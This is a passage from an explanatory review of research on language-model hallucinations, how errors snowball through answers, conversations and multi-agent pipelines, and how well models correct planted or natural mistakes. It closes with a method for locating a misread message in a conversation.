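When told to think step by step before answering, the models got none of the senator questions wrong, at most 10% of the prime questions and at most 30% of the flight questions. But in about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers, the reasoning contained a claim that GPT-4 could recognise as false. Today's reasoning models usually work through such questions before they answer, so the original examples are mainly of historical interest. A false claim early in a long answer or conversation could still lead to others.

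### HalluHard

Each conversation in HalluHard, Fan and colleagues' test for invented facts, has an opening question and two follow-ups, which a simulated user bases on the conversation so far. The tested model answers each question and must cite a source for every factual claim. Of the 950 opening questions, 250 each are about law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 are about programming. Half of the questions about research papers are based on papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

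To save money, the researchers used only 100 opening questions in each of the first three subjects. An automatic judge built on GPT-5-mini checks up to five claims in each reply. It searches the web, reads the cited source in full if it can, and decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. In programming, the judge instead looks for packages and functions that don't exist, and a reply containing even one counts as a hallucination.

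HalluHard's web page, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, gives an example in which a model describes SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The model cites the right paper, but according to that paper, SimpleQA's answers must not change over time. A reader who only checked that the paper existed would miss the mistake.

The judge is strict. In law, it rejects a citation with a wrong year, and a description that the source only partly supports. The rates in the next table are therefore not the share of claims that are completely made up. They are percentages of claims in the first three subjects and of replies in programming:

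| Model | Average | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 46.4 | 79.4 | 72.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 53.8 | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and web search | 38.2 | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
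| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 30.2 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best, averaging about 30%, compared with 60% without search. In the three subjects with cited claims, search lowered its rate from 71% to 31%.

Search helped models find real sources more than it helped them describe those sources correctly. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% with search, but the cited source still didn't support 51.6% of the claims. One reason may be that the models couldn't open PDF files, the format in which many papers are published.

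More reasoning didn't always help either. In law, GPT-5.2's rate was 28.8% at low reasoning effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, while Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% throughout.

### Later replies and repeated references

In law, research and medicine, the models hallucinated more in later replies. Fan and colleagues attribute this to self-conditioning, the effect that planted errors had on running sums. As evidence, they counted how many of the false references in the first reply to a research question came up again later:

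| Model | False references in the first reply | Repeated later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 (20.5%) |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 152 | 19 (12.5%) |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 (5.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 (3.9%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 433 | 16 (3.7%) |

Some errors clearly carry over, but most of these references never came up again, so the repeated ones are weak evidence that earlier errors cause most of the later increase.

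The questions also change during a conversation. In programming, hallucinations became less common in later replies. The researchers suggest this is because users move from building a whole program to fixing one function, which gives the model fewer chances to invent something. In law or medicine, a narrower question may have the opposite effect because it requires more obscure details. To test whether later errors come from earlier ones or from the changing questions, one could correct the first reply, keep the follow-up questions the same and see whether the later replies improve.

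A separate test with 350 short questions suggests that obscure details cause problems on their own. Models were more likely to decline questions about made-up artworks and papers than about real but little-known ones. The researchers suggest that models have seen just enough about little-known things to make guessing worthwhile. Gemma 2 2B's lower confidence about invented countries, described earlier, fits this explanation.

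Newer models did better on HalluHard, with GPT-5.2 improving on GPT-5, and all the companies in the table have since released stronger ones. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (November 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on finding hallucinations in existing text. Models that hallucinated less when writing were also better at finding the invented passages, probably because both tasks depend on knowing the facts. If so, the models that hallucinate most may also be the worst at checking their own replies.

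### Do bigger models snowball faster?

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that bigger models are more accurate at the start of an answer but that their accuracy falls faster as they write. The study tested open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with reasoning turned off. The models wrote long factual answers, such as biographies. Claude split each answer into claims and searched the web to label each one as supported or unsupported.

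One measure compares neighbouring claims. If U is an unsupported claim and S a supported one, the relative risk is

RR = P(next is U | this is U) / P(next is U | this is S)

Some topics are simply harder than others, which would make unsupported claims cluster in the same answers. To reduce this effect, Chakrabarti also calculated the ratio using only answers that contained both kinds of claim. These are the results for the Qwen3 models, with the difference added:

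| Model size | Next unsupported, after a supported claim | Next unsupported, after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

Larger models make fewer unsupported claims, both after supported claims and after unsupported ones. The ratio between the two rates rises with model size only because the rate after supported claims becomes so low. The difference between the rates hardly changes from 1.7 billion parameters up.

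The ratio also doesn't show that one invention causes the next. Even within one biography, a model may make several unsupported claims in a row because they all concern a little-known part of the person's life. One wrong date can also make two neighbouring claims wrong.

The other measure follows the share of unsupported claims from the start of an answer to the end. If s is the share at the start and e the share at the end, the relative rise is (e − s) / s. The next table shows the results for biographies. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, and they are approximate because those come from different statistical fits:

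| Model size | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise | Unsupported at the end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 66.5% | 39% | 92.2% | 25.7 |
| 8 billion | 42.4% | 63% | 69.2% | 26.8 |
| 14 billion | 15.8% | 127% | 35.9% | 20.1 |
| 32 billion | 13.8% | 230% | 45.5% | 31.7 |

The largest model has by far the biggest relative rise, but it still ends with about half as many unsupported claims as the 4-billion model. A model that starts with a high share of unsupported claims can't have a large relative rise, because the share can't go above 100%. The maximum rise is (1 − s) / s, where s is the starting share. This is 3% for the smallest model, which starts at 97%, about 50% for the 4-billion model, and about 625% for the largest.

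Chakrabarti's statistical model also gives a measure without this limit, the change in the odds that a claim is unsupported, where a probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p). On LongFact++, a set of prompts on 401 topics, the odds grew from start to end by a factor of about 1.5 for the smallest model, 2.7 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 2.2 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 3.1 for the largest. In biographies, the odds grew slightly less for the largest model than for the 4-billion-parameter one. The smallest models do decline less by this measure, but there is no clear trend from 4 billion parameters up.

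Larger models don't always end up more accurate. On a third set of prompts, which covered 48 people and things that real chatbot users had mentioned, the same calculation gives a final share of about 82% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 85% for the largest. The 14-billion-parameter model did better than both, at about 70%, so chance may play a large part in a set this small.

The study provides good evidence that models of many sizes become less accurate as an answer goes on. The claim in its abstract that "Bigger models are less reliable" is misleading, because the larger models usually make fewer unsupported claims at both the start and the end of an answer.

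### An intervention with a larger model

To test for a cause, Chakrabarti had a larger model of the same family run alongside the one writing the answer. For each possible next token x, the disagreement between them is

δ(x) = ln p(x) − ln p′(x)

where p is the writing model's probability and p′ the larger model's. A large positive value means that the writing model favours a token that the larger one considers unlikely, such as a wrong year in a biography. If μ is the average disagreement, weighted by the writing model's own probabilities, then

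average of δ² = μ² + Var(δ)

The variance, Var(δ), measures how unevenly the models disagree across the possible tokens. Chakrabarti calls it risk and proposes that it drives later invented facts. As the Qwen3 models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the variance shrank, but its share of the total rose from 31% to 49%.

Whenever the larger model strongly preferred a token that the writing model underrated, software briefly replaced the writing model's probabilities with new ones:

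q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

The term with λ makes a token less likely the further its disagreement is from the average. The software set ν to keep the average unchanged and λ to reduce the variance to a half or three-quarters of its original value.

Afterwards, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer was 35% to 74% lower in the six models tested. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 34.6% to 12.8%. The answers were about as long as before and contained nearly as many claims. Increasing the variance instead didn't help the Qwen3 and OLMo models, so their improvement probably didn't come just from generating different text.

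The samples were small, with about 20 answers for each of four models, and the figures are for each model's best setting. The larger model also decided where to step in and which tokens to make less likely. Its better knowledge may have prevented many errors directly, whether or not they would have led to others. Chakrabarti describes the result as an upper limit, not a practical method, since it requires a better model at every step.

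A second version changed the probabilities only between one unsupported claim and the next claim. It prevented 21% to 60% of the unsupported second claims. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test used only cases where the second claim had been unsupported, so almost any change to the text could have improved some of them by chance. In the earlier comparison of neighbouring claims, Qwen3-8B followed an unsupported claim with a supported one half of the time. The intervention prevented 33% to 39% of that model's unsupported second claims, and writing the passage again without it might have prevented as many.

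### Why uncertainty-based detectors can miss later inventions

Many methods for detecting hallucinations look for signs that the model is unsure. A common measure is entropy, −Σ p(x) ln p(x), which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when one token is almost certain.

In Chakrabarti's experiment, entropy jumped at the start of the first unsupported claim, but half of the increase disappeared in less than one token. The disagreement with the larger model lasted several times longer. After a model writes a wrong birthplace, for example, it may have little uncertainty about how to finish the sentence, so low entropy at that point doesn't indicate whether the birthplace was right.

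Semantic entropy compares whole answers. The model answers the same prompt 25 times, and a second program checks whether each answer supports, contradicts or doesn't address the claim being tested. If the answers are divided, the score is high and the claim is suspect. For Qwen3-8B, the average score was 0.255 for the first unsupported claim in a series and 0.167 for those that directly followed it. Across four models, the later claims scored 28% to 34% lower than the first ones, although they were almost four times as common.

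Chakrabarti attributes this to the model's confidence after it has committed to a false claim. But the 25 answers all start again from the prompt and may not contain that claim. They may never mention the later details that depend on it. All 25 would then count as not addressing those details, giving a score of zero, which the detector would treat as agreement.

The comparison also covers only unsupported claims. If the scores of supported claims fell by the same amount later in an answer, a detector could still tell the two kinds of claim apart by adjusting its threshold. So the result shows that later inventions produce a weaker signal, but not how many a well-adjusted detector would miss.

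### False premises about images

In Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, the false information comes from a simulated user. Each of the 2,000 test conversations has six questions about an image. The third assumes something false about it, the fourth refers back to the false detail with a word like "it", and the fifth asks the model to draw a conclusion from it. The last tells the model to look at the image again. GPT-5 judged the replies of 11 models, including these (in percent correct):

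| Model | Question 1 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 | Question 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 | 65.6 | 69.3 | 64.0 | 62.6 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 46.7 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 51.0 | 24.3 | 10.6 | 74.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.4 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 33.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash often rejected the false detail at first but then usually accepted it when asked to reason from it. ByteDance's Seed-1.6 hardly got worse, so the decline isn't inevitable. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL answered 9.4% of the fifth questions correctly and the 8-billion-parameter version 5.1%, which is weak evidence against the idea that snowballing gets worse with model size.

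The high scores on the last question show that the models could still use the image. But the user had told them to look again, which also hinted that something was wrong, so the scores don't show that models recover by themselves. The six questions also differ in difficulty. Seed-1.6 answered only 37.8% of the second questions correctly, before the main false premise appeared, so snowballing may not explain every change in the scores.

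### Invented figures passed between agents

Some products divide a task among several agents, each of which sees only the previous agent's text. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested this arrangement with questions about companies' financial reports. One agent collected figures, the second analysed them, the third wrote a report and the last reviewed it without access to the sources. They planted 346 errors in the first agent's output, changing most of the figures by 15% to 40%.

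In one example, Boeing's cost of goods sold is given as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst agent uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, and the writer agent attributes the increase to supply problems. The reviewer agent approves the report because it is internally consistent. Each agent has done its job, but the report now contains a false trend and a made-up reason for it.

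GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the sources, flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the first agent's output and 50.9% in the final report. A program that compared the numbers with reference data found 91.9% and 67.1%, respectively. Neither method found 23.7% of the planted errors in the final report. Some of those errors may have been harmless, because an agent can leave out a wrong figure before it reaches the final report.

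The researchers then ran the task with Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared three arrangements:

| Check | Planted errors that survived | Reports without a planted error | Quality, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 18.6% | 4.16 |
| At the end only | 58.4% | 20.0% | 4.44 |
| After each handoff | 16.2% | 68.6% | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. Their comparison partly guarantees this result, because the final check could only detect errors, while the checks at handoffs also passed corrections to the next agent. A fairer test would let the last agent revise the report after the final check. Still, it makes sense to check a figure before other agents use it, and the first check alone caught 75.4% of the errors.

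The lower quality score is also partly misleading, because the judge scored only the report's consistency. In about a third of the cases where a check caught an error, the next agent dropped the wrong figure without using the correct one, which left a gap in the report.

The paper also offers a formula for predicting how many errors survive, which multiplies the shares that escape each check:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

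The prediction that 10.6% of the errors would escape all three checks assumes that each check is equally likely to catch an error whether or not the earlier ones missed it. The actual figure was 23.1%, more than twice as high. The checks all used the same method and tended to miss the same errors, so the second and third added only 1.5 percentage points to what the first had caught.

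## A wrong step planted in the model's own answer

The snowballing experiments showed that models often reject their own false claims when those claims appear in a new conversation. A more direct test puts the same mistake once in the user's message and once in the model's own unfinished answer. If the model corrects the mistake only in the user's message, its failure to correct it in its own answer isn't due to a lack of knowledge.

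### Asking a model to check its work

Earlier researchers simply asked models to review their answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and then answer again. The models got no outside help, such as a hint about whether the first answer was right. These are some of the results, in percent correct:

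| Model | Questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School-level maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | School-level maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | School-level maths | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

None of the review prompts tested raised accuracy above that of the first answer. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, but when it changed one, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions of each kind, so its smaller drops in accuracy may be due to chance.

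Previous studies had reported large gains from self-correction, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Each question has five options, so guessing up to twice more among the remaining options after a wrong answer would raise the score to about 88%.

Huang and colleagues concluded that models couldn't properly judge whether their reasoning was right. Models have since become much better at this. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) asked models to find the first wrong step in faulty solutions. In arithmetic, GPT-4 found it 44.0% of the time and the reasoning model o3 found it 91.0% of the time.

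Reasoning training explains only part of the progress. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B found far more errors than the ordinary version in word sorting (50.8% against 2.8%), but the two were almost equal in arithmetic. Asking a model for a second attempt may also work better now. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reports that some reasoning models were more accurate after revising their answers, though not all of these gains are statistically significant.

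### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compares how models respond to an error in the user's message and in their own reply. One question is what 1 + 1 equals. In the first version, the user's message contains the question and the sentence "The answer is 3." In the second, the software writes that sentence at the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. In the published example, the model corrects the user but ends its own reply without correcting the error.

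The benchmark has 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school-level maths solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake, and 448 solutions to harder problems with mistakes that a language model had really made. If A is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer, then

blind spot = 1 − A(error in the model's reply) / A(error in the user's message)

The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for 14 open models without reasoning. In the last two rows, the software also added a word after the error:

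| Where the error is | Trivial questions | School-level maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| Model's reply | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Model's reply, followed by "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Model's reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |

The average blind spot was 64.5%, meaning that the models' success rate was 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in their own reply. This is not the share of errors they missed. The effect was smaller but still large in two commercial models, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

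Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The word doesn't identify the wrong step or give the right answer, so the models evidently could correct many of these errors but didn't start doing so on their own.

However, the two positions differ in whether the model has to keep writing, as well as in who seems to have made the error. A model has to reply to a user's message, but it can stop once its own reply contains a complete answer. Adding "Wait" makes it unnatural to stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of a statement's author from the effect of its position in the conversation. Every answer in the benchmark contains an error, so the scores can't show whether "Wait" also makes models abandon right answers, which was the main problem when Huang and colleagues asked models to review their answers.

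### Training on polished answers

Tsui's explanation is that ordinary models learn from polished answers, which rarely show anyone making a mistake and correcting it. In five common training datasets, the median example contained no words such as "Wait", "However" or "Hmm". In two large sets of examples written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words. Those examples are also much longer, which alone would raise the count.

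Tsui provides better evidence by training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from reasoning models, over 98% of them not about maths. After training, the model's accuracy when its own reply contained a school-level maths error rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its average blind spot fell by 76.0%. This slightly overstates the improvement, because the blind spot also shrinks when accuracy on errors in the user's message falls, and that accuracy fell from 65.2% to 55.6%.

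The model's internal activations differ depending on whether the error is in the user's message or the model's own reply. Tsui measured this difference and used it to shift Llama's activations towards the pattern for a user's message, while leaving the error in the model's reply. Accuracy on the school-level problems rose from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, compared with 2.8% for a random shift of the same size. The role label therefore affects whether the model corrects an error, at least in the two small models given this test.

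Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a wrong step in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, the software also repeated the step, labelled as a user message, the output of a tool or a note from memory. GPT-4o explicitly rejected the step in 40% of cases without the repetition and 90% when it was repeated as a user message. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 53% and 93%. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B rejected the step in 77% of cases without the repetition, and no label made a statistically significant difference to its rate.

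Each figure comes from only 30 problems, and the test exaggerates how often models fail to correct the wrong step because it counts only explicit rejections. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong step. Repeating the step also draws attention to it. In a control experiment, Chen and colleagues found that setting the repeated step apart with brackets or tags, without naming a source, accounted for part of the increase.

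### Planted thoughts in reasoning models

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's test. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found them much more fragile. They used four kinds of unhelpful text:

- rambling with no information about the problem
- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
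- a wrong solution to the right question

Five versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, were first asked whether a passage of reasoning, or "thought", was useful for a given problem. The thought was then planted at the start of the model's own reasoning, and the model continued from there. The larger models recognised nearly all the irrelevant thoughts when asked, but planting unhelpful thoughts lowered accuracy by up to 92% of its original value. The models struggled even to recognise wrong solutions, because that requires checking the work or solving the problem again.

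Larger models were better at recognising unhelpful thoughts, but not always at recovering from them. When the planted text was the first tenth of an irrelevant thought, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Two other model families showed a similar pattern. The 70-billion-parameter model continued in the style of the irrelevant thought in 28 of 30 failures. It stopped to reconsider something in 29 of the 30, but only while working on the wrong problem.

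Telling the models to look for mistakes had almost no effect. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a planted wrong solution or a planted full-length thought about an altered question raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points. Accuracy was still at most about half of what the models achieved without planted text.

von Recum and colleagues found much better recovery in nine reasoning models. They took a model's own correct reasoning, cut it off at some point, and replaced the last remaining step, for example with a calculation error, a false fact or the start of an unrelated thought. The model then continued eight times. In most cases, the models reached the right answer in at least five of the eight, and larger models usually did better than smaller ones. The two strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps, with some of their own reasoning between each.

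They consider the earlier design less realistic because the planted text has no connection to the model's reasoning. But their own test is easier in that the model keeps its correct earlier steps and has to overcome only one bad one, whereas Yang and colleagues sometimes planted an entire solution. The newer test also uses only problems that every model had already solved. Planting the bad step earlier hurt performance more, which fits the poor results when the planted text came first.

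The effect of model size seems to depend on the kind of error. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) put errors into the reasoning of 13 models. Small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy when the errors were arithmetic, while larger models lost far less. More knowledge helps a model correct a calculation, but it may help less when the planted reasoning is about a different problem, since a capable model can continue that reasoning convincingly.

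Expressing doubt seems to help models recover. Von Recum and colleagues found that models wrote more sentences such as "Wait, that's not quite right" just after a planted step. When another model reworded the reasoning without changing its meaning, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell from about 15% to 7%, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change.

Adding "Wait" usually raised the share of problems on which the models recovered by only a few percentage points, partly because that share was already high. The largest average gain, 20.5 points, came after an unrelated thought early in the reasoning. "Wait" made almost no difference after a correct step written by another model, which suggests that it doesn't lead reasoning models to abandon sound work. The ordinary models in Tsui's experiment might behave differently.

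### Is a planted error like a real one?

Researchers can plant the same error in the model's own answer and in the user's message. If the model corrects it in one place, it has the knowledge to correct it in the other. When the error is one the model really made, it may lack that knowledge. Tsui also took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

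Qwen2.5-7B overcame 89.5% of the planted school-level errors when they were in the user's message, but only 6.4% of its own errors on another set of maths problems. Those problems were often harder, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that changing the label would correct few of a small model's real mistakes. Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a minimum for the share of errors that the models knew enough to catch. But some of those corrections may have been luck, because a second attempt at a problem sometimes succeeds by chance.

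A planted mistake is often one the model wouldn't have made. The model's own mistakes come from continuations it assigns high probability, so it may repeat a mistake if it checks the step the same way it produced it.

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on worked solutions in which a planted error was followed by an admission of the mistake and the right step. On small Sudoku puzzles, Qwen2.5 then recognised 94% of new planted errors but only 8% of the errors it made itself. In multiplication, it recognised 78% of its own errors but corrected only 40%. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the same wrong step.

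Unfamiliar types of error don't explain the gap in multiplication, because the program that planted the errors could reproduce at least 95% of the natural ones exactly. The natural errors came from a counterpart of each tested model, trained only on correct solutions, so they were similar but not identical to the tested model's own errors.

Planted text can also distort a test because the model may treat it as someone else's work. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, recognised text planted against its preferences in 9% to 35% of cases, with no false alarms. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judge their work most favourably when they have just generated it, so tests with planted text may understate how often models miss their own mistakes.

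### Diagnoses that change as evidence arrives

Models correct their own answers much more readily when they receive new information. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, split 1,035 medical cases into pieces such as symptoms, history and laboratory results. The model first saw a multiple-choice question and an instruction to wait until it had enough information to answer. It then received one piece per message, and could answer at any point and change its answer later.

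Models often answered early, with more than 55% of answers coming in the first two turns. These are results for MedQA, the largest of the five sets of cases, in percent of the cases each model answered:

| Model | First answer right | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7 | 6.2 | 0.6 | 93.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5 | 20.0 | 1.7 | 94.8 |
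| o4-mini | 76.3 | 18.9 | 1.7 | 93.6 |
| Med42 70B, a medical model | 38.5 | 34.2 | 4.3 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.2 | 9.6 | 16.0 | 29.8 |

GPT-5-mini's first answer was wrong in 23.5% of cases. It corrected about 85% of those wrong answers and abandoned about 2% of its right ones. Qwen2.5-3B corrected 15% of its wrong answers and abandoned 44% of its right ones, even though the evidence was becoming more complete.

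Fang and colleagues call these changes self-correction, but a model may change its answer because the next message contains a test result that rules it out, which is different from finding a mistake by rereading its own reasoning. A high rate of changes from wrong to right can also result from poor initial guesses. Med42 70B answered 99.9% of the time before it received any information about the patient.

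For the stronger models, answering early did little lasting harm. GPT-5-mini's final accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 95.0% when the question came only after all the evidence. The main danger is that someone acts on the first answer. Answering early did lower Med42 70B's final accuracy, which was 68.3% when the question came first and 79.0% when it came last.

Laboratory results seemed to prompt GPT-5-mini to answer early. It gave its first answer in the turn containing the results in 75.0% of cases when that was the second of ten turns, 13.9% when it was the fifth and 8.3% when it was the tenth. The decline exaggerates the effect of timing, because the model had already answered many of the cases before the later turns.

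### Current agents and mistakes that nobody planted

Agents often get no new evidence that they have made a mistake. For example, an agent that turns on roaming for the wrong phone line receives a message that the change succeeded. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 mistakes that agents had made on their own. They restored the conversation and the software to the point just after each mistake, then had 12 models, including GPT-6.1-sol, continue from there.

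The best model fully recovered in 16% of runs without help and 27% with guidance on how to repair the damage. To fully recover, the model had to undo the error and finish the task, and in conversations with a simulated customer it also had to disclose the error. Fifteen of the mistakes were impossible to undo, and the researchers couldn't establish whether another 57 could be fixed. The mistakes arose naturally, but in most runs the tested model was continuing the work of another model that had made the mistake.

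In one group of tasks, telling the model that it had made a mistake, or even which action was wrong, made almost no difference. Guidance on how to repair the error raised the number of corrected errors from 10 to 70 in 228 runs where a fix was known to exist. In a maths problem, a model that hesitates can recalculate the wrong step, but the agents in these tasks also had to work out what their action had changed and how to reverse it.

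## Finding the misread message and repairing the conversation

A user who rejects an answer often doesn't explain where the misunderstanding began. The assistant then knows that it misunderstood something, but not which message it misread. It can start again and lose everything it understood correctly, or carry on and probably repeat the mistake. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes a third option, called LOCI, which estimates which message the assistant misread so that it can correct that misreading and keep the rest of what it understood.

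### One rejected flight and three suspects

LOCI needs a list of candidates, meaning everything the user might want. Each exchange adds an update, a constraint that allows some candidates and excludes others. The working state is the list of updates so far, and the assistant proposes a candidate that all of them allow. If one update wrongly excludes what the user wants, every later proposal will be wrong until the assistant removes that update.

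In the paper's example, a user looking for a flight writes "Not before 6 p.m.", and the assistant records a departure before 6 p.m. Suppose it then correctly records that the user wants a direct flight and a price under $400. It has four flights to choose from:

| Flight | Update 1: before 6 p.m. | Update 2: direct | Update 3: under $400 | Weight | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | meets | meets | meets | none (rejected) | 0 |
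| B | meets | breaks | breaks | 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00225 | 0.05 |
| C | breaks | meets | meets | 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0405 | 0.90 |
| D | breaks | breaks | meets | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.00225 | 0.05 |

Only flight A meets all three constraints, so the assistant proposes it, and the user rejects it. The software then calculates a weight for each remaining flight by multiplying together 0.9 for every update the flight meets and 0.05 for every update it breaks. The 0.9 is the assumed probability that the assistant reads a message correctly. The 0.05 is the probability of a misreading, 0.1, times 0.5, the assumed probability that a misreading would produce this particular constraint.

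The belief in a flight is the probability that the user wants it. If all the flights were equally likely at the start, it is the flight's weight divided by the sum of the weights, here 0.045. The score of an update is the total belief in the candidates it excludes:

score of update i = Σ b(x), summed over every candidate x that update i excludes

Update 1 excludes C and D, so its score is 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95. Update 2 excludes B and D and scores 0.10, while update 3 excludes only B and scores 0.05. The departure time is therefore the most likely to have been misread. An assistant that checked the most recent updates first would have asked about the price and the stops before the departure time.

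The scores don't have to add up to 1, because the assistant may have misread several messages. Their sum, here 1.10, is the expected number of misread updates.

### Keeping, checking or dropping an update

The software compares the highest update score with two thresholds. If the score is above the higher threshold, the software drops that update without asking the user. If the score is between the two, it checks the update by asking the user a question such as "Do you want to leave before 6 p.m.?" If the score is below the lower threshold, it keeps the remaining updates and the assistant carries on. If the software drops update 1, flight C is the only remaining flight that meets the other two constraints, and the assistant can propose it immediately.

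Checking an update takes one turn. Dropping it adds no turns if it was wrong, but if it was right, the assistant has to find out the same thing again. If that takes R turns and the update's score is c, dropping adds (1 − c) × R turns on average, so it takes fewer turns than checking when c > 1 − 1/R. With a score of 0.95, it makes sense to drop the departure time unless recovering it would take more than 20 turns. This is a simplification, and Morosini and colleagues instead chose the thresholds that worked best on other conversations.

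### Results with planted errors

The main test is a game of 20 Questions, in which the assistant asks yes-or-no questions to identify an animal, food, object or place from a list of 21 to 37 candidates. The researchers planted misreadings by applying the answer to a different question, so that it ruled out the right candidate. They varied the probability of a misreading from 10% to 50% per turn.

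At a 50% error rate, LOCI ranked a misread update first in 74.4% of the failed games. Counting, the next best method, did so in 62.8%. Counting ranks each update by how many candidates would become possible if the assistant removed only that update. The failed games had about five updates, of which 2.7 were wrong on average, so a random ranking succeeded in 54.9%. At a 10% error rate, LOCI and Counting were almost equal, at 50.9% and 50.0%, and with exactly one planted error Counting did slightly better. LOCI therefore outperforms Counting mainly when a conversation contains several misreadings.

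Even that advantage depends on knowing how often the assistant misreads messages. The researchers gave LOCI the true error rate. When they had it assume 90% reliability in the games where half of the updates were at risk, its success rate fell to 64.3%, barely above Counting's. In these games they also set the second factor, 0.5 in the flight example, to 1. At an assumed reliability of 50%, meeting and breaking a constraint then have the same weight, so all the remaining candidates are equally likely and the update that excludes the most candidates scores highest. The 74.4% result comes from this simple rule.

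The next table shows how many extra turns each method needed to reach the right answer after the first failure. Extra turns include questions, checks and further wrong guesses. The second column gives results for a harder version with 200 bird species.

| Method | 20 Questions | Birds | Free conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCI, keeping, checking or dropping | 9.99 | 20.51 | 8.14 |
| LOCI, always checking | 12.04 | 21.86 | 11.97 |
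| LOCI, always dropping | 30.18 | 217.01 | 11.10 |
| Counting, always checking | 13.48 | 23.82 | 20.97 |
| Most recent update first, always checking | 13.84 | 25.81 | 20.17 |
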